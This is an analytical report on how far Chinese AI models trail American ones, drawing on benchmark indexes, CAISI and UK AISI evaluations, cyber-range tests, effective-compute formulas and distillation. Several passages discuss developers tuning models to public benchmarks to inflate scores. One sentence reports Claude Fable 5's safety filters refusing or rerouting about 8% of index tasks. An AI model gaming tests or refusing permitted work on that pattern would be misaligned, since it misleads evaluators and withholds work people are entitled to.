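The ECI reduces the problem of benchmark choice, but it can only pool the benchmarks that exist. It also leaves out rankings such as Arena's web-development contest, where K3 came first, because they don't produce a score between 0 and 1. Newer tests of professional work can give very different results. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for agents that do tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts and Fable 5.1 passed 9.6%. Tencent's Hy4 Preview passed 1.6%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2%, and GLM 5.3 0.4%, while K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none.

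These results suggest that American models have a larger lead on difficult office tasks than on common benchmarks. But they come from one subject with a very strict pass mark, and the differences between American models are also large. GPT-6 Astra passed less than half as many attempts as Sonnet 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than two of the Chinese models. Scores this close to zero can't be converted into a gap in months, for the same reason that scores close to 100% can't.

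Training towards benchmarks probably makes the gap look too small. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known test, which raises its score there without improving it much elsewhere. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the bias would favour China. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which protects the index from selective reporting but not from this kind of training.

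American companies also have unreleased models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because it wasn't released. Even released models can score below their full ability. When Fable 5's safety filters flagged a question, the model refused to answer or passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8, which happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5 still led Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by more than seven points.

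The effect of unreleased models depends on which gap one measures. Mythos Preview was well above K3, so it raises the target for the forward-looking gap. It changes the backward-looking gap only if it passed K3's level before any released model did. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Counting from that date lengthens K3's backward-looking gap only slightly, from 4.4 to 4.7 months, though OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro before its release.

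Chinese companies also finish models before they publish them, so the correction to the gap is the difference between the two countries' delays. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the gap, which is plausible for early 2026. If American companies hold back their best models for longer, comparisons of released models will understate the American lead by more, and outsiders will have no good way to measure the error.

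Token use could also hide part of the gap, because the index does not penalize reasoning models for the extra tokens they write. scaling01 judges that K3 needs more tokens than American models for similar results, so some of its score may come from using more compute per answer. The American Pro models benefit in the same way, and removing them from the comparison shortens the gap. Axios reports that K3 costs 40% less than Opus 4.8, but price is a poor measure of compute because it also depends on profit margins, which a company may cut to win customers. A proper correction would compare models at equal compute per answer, which requires figures that the closed developers keep secret.

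## What government tests and unseen questions show

Pooling benchmark scores doesn't correct for developers training their models towards well-known tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests. Some of their questions have never been public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI chooses its benchmarks before it sees any results. When it tests models as agents, it gives them all the same software tools and token budget.

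The budget matters because a model that can keep trying for longer usually solves more tasks. CAISI measures it in "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads adds 0.23, and every token it reads, whether new or re-read, adds another 0.02. Agents re-read their earlier work at every step, so the total can be very large. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and processes 10 million input tokens in all has used 546,000 weighted tokens. That is over CAISI's limit for one of its programming tests but well within the limit of a million for another. Equal token budgets still don't mean equal computing, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one.

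### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI combines its results with a simpler relative of the method behind the ECI. It gives each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because difficulty is the only number it estimates for each task. The ECI also fits a slope for each benchmark, while CAISI assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

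CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the DeepSeek model 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

Each score has a 95% margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the factor lies between about 11 and 18. Its effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is:

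| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

As with the ECI, the same gap looks much smaller on easy tasks. Ratios between whole-benchmark scores are also smaller than 14, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4

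CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results in May. The nine benchmarks cover five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
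| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Poor configuration would also have lowered V4 Pro's scores, so CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce the company's GPQA-Diamond result.

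V4 Pro scored within one point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it was 16 points behind Opus 4.6 and 34 behind GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 behind GPT-5.5. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used is "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen the questions.

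The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, suggest that the older public tests have become too easy to separate a middling model from a very good one. That would be a simpler explanation of DeepSeek's results than that it trained V4 Pro for the public tests. GPT-5.4 mini scored within four points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests that both took. If tuning had inflated only DeepSeek's public scores, V4 Pro should have done much worse on PortBench than an American model with similar public scores, but it scored three points higher. OpenAI may have tuned its model too, so these results don't rule out tuning.

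A public test can also reveal a large gap if it is hard enough. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public cyber test, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as V4 Pro. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% from a subset of the tasks, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap.

CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

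### Objections to the eight-month estimate

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks happen to suit American models. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, which would defeat the test's purpose. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description, which would help people judge whether the tasks are representative. But the estimate doesn't depend on PortBench alone, since ARC-AGI-2 and the public cyber test also show wide gaps.

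The weighting is also open to dispute. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so in the suite above ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. An average that gave more weight to science and mathematics would put V4 Pro closer to the frontier. Equal weights are a reasonable default because they prevent CAISI from adjusting the result afterwards, but there is no empirical basis for counting abstract reasoning as exactly a fifth of capability.

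CAISI also has a reason to choose tests that show American models ahead, because the Commerce Secretary who oversees it wants that result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

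CAISI's main answer is that it committed to the suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks by their results. Readers mostly have to trust it on this, but some of its findings are evidence against a biased choice of tests. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's model was usually cheaper. The British institute also reached the same result as CAISI on the cyber ability of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, the only comparison that both made independently.

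### CAISI's results over time

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement. CAISI measured its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, at 56.2%, compared with 54.8% for V3.1 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. On one mathematics test, it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. Chinese models had already matched US models in competition mathematics but still trailed them in work that takes many steps.

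Progress was faster in the following months. Digital Today reports that CAISI scored V4 Pro about 200 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That gap means V4 Pro has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found in July that the model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and two of three mathematics tests, but scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

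The fall from eight months to six may not be real progress. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about two points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests in the July report, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 did better on the cyber test, by 39% to 32%. CAISI had also changed its suite, dropping ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had done badly, and adding a second cyber test. Fixing a suite in advance guards against selective reporting within one evaluation, but it doesn't make results from different suites comparable.

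Small choices in the test setup also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than most of the differences between leading models on those tests.

CAISI's series shows no sign that the gap in months widened between late 2025 and mid-2026, but the gap in capability may have grown. On SWE-Bench Verified, the best generally available American model in CAISI's tables had 1.6 times the best Chinese model's odds of solving a task in the 2025 tests, 1.5 times in May 2026 and 2.2 times in July. The July figure is 2.8 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The increase is only suggestive, because this is a single public benchmark and CAISI may have changed its setup between reports. It is consistent with the ECI, on which the same number of months now represents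 a larger difference in capability.

### Cyber tests

Cyber ability is the other area where governments have repeatedly measured the gap. They usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is now nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically minded novice could do to tasks that need an expert. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

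AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a long chain of steps by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier of cyber ability even at its release.

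AISI estimates from these results that the gap is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed for short tasks. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because AISI tested only two new models and used few ranges, and V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones implies a gap of more than seven months. A model can also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks cyber skill. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

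Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the newest American models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks completed at the highest level | not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

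*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the precise averages on ExploitBench as 32.2% and 76.2%. K3 also completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The two institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

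Much of the 44-percentage-point difference came from a large, recent jump at the American frontier, so it doesn't necessarily mean a very long delay. In CAISI's July report, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38%, not far above K3. GPT-5.5 was only about three months older than K3, so the test shows that K3 was at least about three months behind, but not how much more.

K3 scored poorly on cyber tests but well on programming benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference, because Anthropic's filters block advanced cyber answers, which keeps them out of any data copied from Claude. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level filters for the test, so the results reflect underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get.

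Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer to an American one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the easiest range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. There were too few attempts to tell which model is better.

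Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, so the gap is four months. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the gap is five months for anyone who wants to run the model independently. The gap could be longer if an earlier American model was almost as good. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks over Mythos Preview, from April.

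AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, but Martin reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did. He also cites an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably reach the current closed frontier in 2027, which could mean a wait of anywhere from one month to a year.

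Epoch AI's cyber index applies the ECI's method to cyber benchmarks. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* places that between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months.

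This gap looks longer than AISI's latest result because Epoch AI counted back from October, while AISI counts from the open model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counted from August, the gap on Epoch AI's index is about four to five months, which agrees well with AISI's result. Some scores on the index come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

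### Old and new versions of the same test

PortBench differs from the public tests in content as well as secrecy, so it can't isolate the effect of having seen the questions. A cleaner check is to compare a model's scores on an old test with its scores on a new edition of similar difficulty. If the model learned the old questions, or learned only to solve problems much like them, it should score lower on the new edition.

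The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, has new questions every year. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer exam was probably no harder. In Artificial Analysis's results for both years, the seven Chinese models scored an average of 21% (about 14 percentage points) lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while the twelve Western models averaged 10% (about four points) lower.

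The Chinese models varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell only from 84% to 82%, about as little as the best American models, while MiniMax-M1 fell from 85% to 61%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 89% on the 2024 questions and OpenAI's o3 scored 90%, but R1-0528 then fell 13 points and o3 only two.

The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant. If the groups were alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Measuring losses as percentages also gives weak models a lot of weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 15% to 6%, which counts as a 60% loss, and without it the average Western loss would be about 6%.

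Other testers found a smaller gap between Chinese and Western models. In results from GAIR, an academic research group, Chinese models lost 19.4% and Western ones 15.6%. In results from Vals, a testing company, they lost almost the same amount, 11.2% and 10.8%. Both sets of results included many weak models, which makes their averages noisy, but neither supports a large national difference.

Even a secure difference would have more than one possible explanation. A model's training data may have included the 2024 questions, or the model may have been trained so heavily on that style of problem that it performs badly when the questions change slightly. Some of the 2025 questions also closely resembled older ones on the internet, and any model that finished training after February 2025 could have been trained on the exam itself. Such exposure to the 2025 material would make the measured losses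 too small, possibly by different amounts for each developer.

Newer evidence comes from work tasks that weren't written as benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, sees similar brittleness in Kimi K3 and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. Clark's view is an informed impression and Epoch AI's 11 tasks are a small sample, but both are consistent with the results on PortBench.

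### How far the choice of questions moves the gap

Two models have results from enough tests to show the effect of the questions while the model stays the same:

| Model | Questions | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's long cyber range | over 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's five domains | about 8 |
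| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's four domains | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's long cyber range | almost 7 |

The choice of questions changes V4 Pro's estimated gap by about six months, while different counting rules changed Kimi K3's gap on the ECI by about three. Most of the disagreement over V4 Pro therefore comes from differences in the questions testers used.

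Keeping the questions secret seems to account for the smaller part of this effect. The shortest gap comes from tests that the developer selected, many of which the best models have nearly mastered, and the longer gaps come from tasks that are difficult or take many steps. Estimates that don't rely on the developer's selection range from four months to about eight, partly because the gap really does differ between skills. A country can be four months behind at short cyber tasks and seven months behind at long ones, so a single figure is always an average over the skills the testers included.

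## From months behind to a gap in effective compute

Analysts can't directly compare a gap in months with a gap in training compute because the units differ. If they know how fast the leader's effective compute has been growing, they can convert the months into a ratio of effective compute. Comparing that ratio with the gap in training compute then gives the trailing side's relative efficiency.

### Deriving the formula

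Suppose the leader's effective compute, E_L, has been growing by a factor of g a year. A trailing side that is m months behind has the effective compute that the leader had m months ago:

E_T = E_L × g^(−m/12)

Here m is the backward-looking gap. If the leader uses G times as much training compute as the trailing side, the trailing side's relative efficiency is

R = (E_T / E_L) ÷ (1/G) = G × g^(−m/12)

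If R is above one, the trailing side gets more from each operation than the leader does. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves R unchanged.

The factor g is the product of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. Take the scaling-law estimate of 2.7-fold a year for efficiency, Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, and a tenfold gap in training compute:

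g = 4.1 × 2.7 ≈ 11

g^(7/12) ≈ 4.1

R = 10 / 4.1 ≈ 2.5

The leader gets only about four times the effective compute from ten times the training compute, so the trailing side looks 2.5 times as efficient. If we replace 2.7 with the catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, g is about 246, the leader's advantage in effective compute is about 25-fold, and R falls to 0.4. The trailing side then looks less than half as efficient as the leader, although the lag and the compute gap are the same. Both results are illustrations, not estimates of China's efficiency.

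The table gives the same calculation for other published rates. The last column shows how many months behind a side with a tenth of the compute would be if its methods were as good as the leader's, calculated as 12 × log G / log g.

| Growth in efficiency per year | g | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Relative efficiency | Lag with equal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× (scaling law) | 11 | 4.1× | 2.5 | 11.5 months |
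| 6× (fitted model with Llama slopes) | 25 | 6.5× | 1.5 | 8.6 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 41 | 8.7× | 1.1 | 7.4 months |
| 16× (catch-up, median) | 66 | 11× | 0.9 | 6.6 months |
| 60× (catch-up, weighted average) | 246 | 25× | 0.4 | 5.0 months |

If the leader's methods improve about 13-fold a year, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute would be seven months behind. A seven-month lag is better than equal methods would produce if the leader's methods improve more slowly than that, and worse if they improve faster.

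### Which rate belongs in the formula

The formula needs the frontier rate because g describes the leader's own progress. Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates only the catch-up rate, which is easier to measure.

A catch-up rate also depends on how wasteful the leading model was. One of Scher's critics suggested separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the second rate would be of much use for estimating the gap between China and the best American companies.

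We can use the catch-up rate to judge whether a follower's compute savings are unusual. In the example, the leader's training compute grew 2.3-fold over the seven months, and the trailing side has a tenth of the leader's present compute. The trailing side has therefore matched the leader's model from seven months ago with 4.4 times less compute than the leader used. At Scher's median rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall fivefold in seven months, so this saving is ordinary for a follower.

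That comparison requires no frontier rate, but calculating relative efficiency does. The analyst must divide the 4.4 by the leader's improvement over the same seven months. If the leader's methods improved at 2.7-fold a year, they improved 1.8-fold in that time, and R is 2.5. At 60-fold a year, they improved 11-fold, and R is 0.4. A trailing side can therefore be a normal follower and still have either better or worse methods than the leader.

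### The newest rates

Capability scores offer another way to find g, without separate growth rates for compute and efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale, and that each unit increase in ln C adds 0.168. That gives

g = exp(0.55 / 0.168) ≈ 26

Better methods account for 0.297 of the 0.55. The remainder corresponds to training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.1 in the example.

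The same slope gives a rough conversion for the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues score Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while the ECI sets them at 130 and 150. On that basis, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9.2 ECI points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so

g = 10^(14 / 9.2) ≈ 33

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold, which combined with 4.1-fold compute growth gives a g of 41. Chinese models were about six months behind on average from January to August 2026. With that lag and a tenfold compute gap, R is 1.7 if g is 33 and 1.6 if g is 41.

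The agreement offers limited reassurance because the slope comes from Llama models that predate reasoning models. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 19 and an R of 2.3, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a g of 134 and an R of 0.9. The growth in training compute is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues note that it is faster among the best models at each date than among notable models generally, but Epoch AI says capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute.

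Converting to ECI points also lets us check the catch-up rate of 60. If effective compute grew 246-fold a year, the frontier should have risen about 22 points a year, well above the observed 14. With the Llama 3.1 slope, the expected rise would be only 16 points, so this is evidence against the higher rate but doesn't rule it out.

An old average is misleading if progress has recently sped up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If the leader's progress doubles in speed, its advantage at a given lag is squared. In the first example, the advantage rises from 4.1 to 17, and R falls from 2.5 to 0.6. With the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers, R would fall only to 1.4.

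A sudden jump by the leader causes a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 ECI points above Kimi K3, equivalent to a 70-fold advantage in effective compute. At the trend rate, K3's backward-looking gap of eight months converts to only a tenfold advantage. Where scores are available, analysts should convert the difference in points directly, because converting from months assumes that the leader advanced steadily. Neither figure is enough to calculate K3's relative efficiency, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed Fable 5.2's training compute.

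### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are a rare pair with scores and at least rough compute estimates for both models. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI and o1 scored 142.7. The three-point difference gives o1 about 2.1 times R1's effective compute. Epoch AI's figures put o1's training compute at ten times R1's, so R1's relative efficiency was about

10 / 2.1 ≈ 4.8

This is much higher than the estimates of 1.6 and 1.7 for the 2026 average. But each score has a 90% interval of about three points, and using opposite ends of the two intervals gives values from 2 to almost 10. The compute figure for o1 is also a guess. If o1 used half as much, R1's relative efficiency would be 2.4.

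The pair is also a favourable case for DeepSeek. R1 came out only a month after the full version of o1, and o1 was the first model of its kind, so OpenAI had little time to make its reasoning methods efficient. A figure for this pair doesn't describe Chinese methods in general.

### Which compute gap belongs in the formula

R is proportional to G, so doubling the compute gap doubles the relative efficiency. The next table keeps the lag at six months and g at 41, so the leader has a 6.4-fold advantage in effective compute.

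| Compute gap | Size | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| National chip stocks | 7× | 1.1 |
| Training compute of one model (R1 and o1) | 10×, a guess | 1.6 |
| Shares of world compute, Google and DeepSeek | 15× | 2.3 |
| Spending, Anthropic and the average of MiniMax and Zhipu AI | over 20× | over 3 |
| Lin Junyang's estimate for American laboratories | 10–100× | 1.6–16 |

The last row comes from Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he says American labs have roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs.

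Only the gap in training compute is comparable to a lag between models. If an American company spends most of its budget on experiments and serving customers, and a Chinese company puts a larger share of its budget into one training run, a formula based on total spending counts the difference as better Chinese methods. Total spending can be used to measure how much capability a company gets from its whole budget, but that is broader than algorithmic efficiency.

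R is uncertain because all three of its inputs are. Suppose efficiency grows by a factor of 2 to 50 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the tenfold compute gap is uncertain by a factor of two either way, and the six-month lag by a month and a half. Treating these as independent 80% ranges gives a central R of 1.6, an 80% range of about 0.5 to 5, and about a 70% chance that R exceeds one. The rate of algorithmic progress accounts for about half of the variance, the compute gap for about a third, and the lag for about a sixth. More precise benchmarks would therefore help less than a better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier.

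### What one number leaves out

An R of one means equal methods only if those methods work equally well at every scale. In the Ant Group experiments, a gain rose by a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, two sides with identical methods and a tenfold compute gap would have an R of 0.8. If scale-dependent methods account for most past progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the leader's efficiency might grow more slowly once it stopped increasing its training compute. We can therefore multiply 4.1 by 2.7 to describe past growth, but not to predict what happens when either factor changes.

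Compute spent on answers can look like training efficiency. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above the standard GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored two points above GPT-5.4. If the two models in each pair had the same training, the extra compute per answer raised the score as much as a 1.7- to 2.1-fold increase in effective compute would. A trailing company could roughly double its apparent efficiency by letting its model write longer answers.

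Reinforcement learning can distort R in either direction. With a tenfold gap in pre-training compute and the same 6.4-fold advantage as in the table, R is 1.6. If reinforcement learning doubles the leader's total compute but adds only a tenth to the trailing side's, the true compute gap is 18-fold and R rises to 2.8. If instead the trailing side's total doubles and the leader's grows by a tenth, the gap is 5.5-fold and R falls to 0.9. Outsiders rarely know which case applies.

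Relative efficiency also ignores the computing resources needed to run a model. scaling01 reports that Michael Truell, chief executive of the programming company Cursor, said Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models are about the size of Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 thinks he was referring to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If so, Kimi K3 needs nearly twice as many parameters to match Opus 4.8, and more memory to run each copy. The amount of arithmetic depends more on the number of parameters used per token, which the American companies don't publish. scaling01 argues that a country with a million of the newest chips could run far more copies at higher speed than one with older chips, even if both had equally capable models.

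A lag in months also depends on the leader's speed, which could change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and the use of American models in research.

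Effective compute makes that question easier to answer. Suppose the leader has a fourfold advantage and stops increasing its training compute, so its effective compute grows only 2.7-fold a year. If the trailing side keeps growing 11-fold a year, it catches up in about 12 months. If part of that growth depended on help from the United States, and losing it cuts the rate to fivefold, catching up takes about 27 months. These rates are invented, but they show why knowing the present lag isn't enough to answer the question.

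### The same problem in economics

Economists use a similar calculation, called growth accounting, to study why output grows. A common version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. Economists measure these and set A, productivity, to whatever value makes the two sides equal. Robert Solow made the method famous in 1957, and A is known as the Solow residual. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had called the unexplained part of growth a measure of our ignorance, since it includes every input that economists have missed or measured badly, as well as better technology.

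Relative efficiency is the same kind of residual, so it includes errors from miscounted inputs and inflated scores as well as real differences in method. Economists have reduced their residual by measuring inputs better, for example by counting an educated worker as more labour than an uneducated one. AI analysts could do the same by counting the compute used for a teacher model or a reinforcement-learning run.

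The AI calculation has an extra weakness. Economists can measure output without knowing productivity, but an analyst who starts from a gap in months must assume how fast the leader's efficiency grew before calculating anyone's effective compute, so any error in that assumption carries over into the result. The first worked example is also partly circular. Its 2.7 comes from a scaling-law study based on the assumption that all developers are equally efficient at any one time, which would make R equal to one, yet the example uses the study's rate to calculate an R of 2.5.

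### Published attempts

Few published estimates of a national gap in effective compute exist, and the main comparisons of the United States and China don't calculate one. Epoch AI concludes that a company with a tenth of its rival's compute probably can't close the whole gap by finding ways to save compute, but it gives no overall figure for relative efficiency. scaling01 argues that the gap in months understates the American lead, but doesn't convert that gap into effective compute either.

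The AI Futures Project comes closest, with a scenario in which China is three to six months behind through 2028, although the United States has five times as much compute. The project explains the short lag mainly by China pooling most of its compute in a single national effort. It expects little difference in methods, because algorithmic secrets leak quickly, and thinks any difference favors the United States. It also doubts that a larger pool of Chinese researchers would change this, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold.

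In the scenario, the compute gap between that national effort and the leading American company is 1.5- to 2-fold. With g at 11 and a lag of three to six months, the formula gives a relative efficiency, R, between about 0.5 and 1.1, and a higher g would make R lower. The scenario therefore implies that Chinese methods are at best about equal to American ones, while the R1 and o1 estimates put DeepSeek well ahead. Most of that disagreement comes from the compute gap, which is at most twofold in the scenario and tenfold between the two models.

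## How much compute distillation saves in experiments

Part of a trailing side's relative efficiency may come from distillation. Experiments with a known teacher and student show how much compute it can save. The savings range from several orders of magnitude to none, depending on the skill and on whose compute the researchers count.

### Training on a teacher's worked answers

DeepSeek describes a typical procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

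1. Collect problems whose answers a program or another model can check.
2. Have the teacher write several solutions to each problem, including its reasoning.
3. Discard solutions that are wrong or hard to read.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pre-training.

DeepSeek collected about 600,000 samples this way from an intermediate version of R1, and added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on this text, although a footnote by Epoch AI calls it strict distillation using R1's token probabilities. A customer could also fine-tune on text from a closed model, as long as the seller shows the model's reasoning.

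Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to find good solutions itself. In DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

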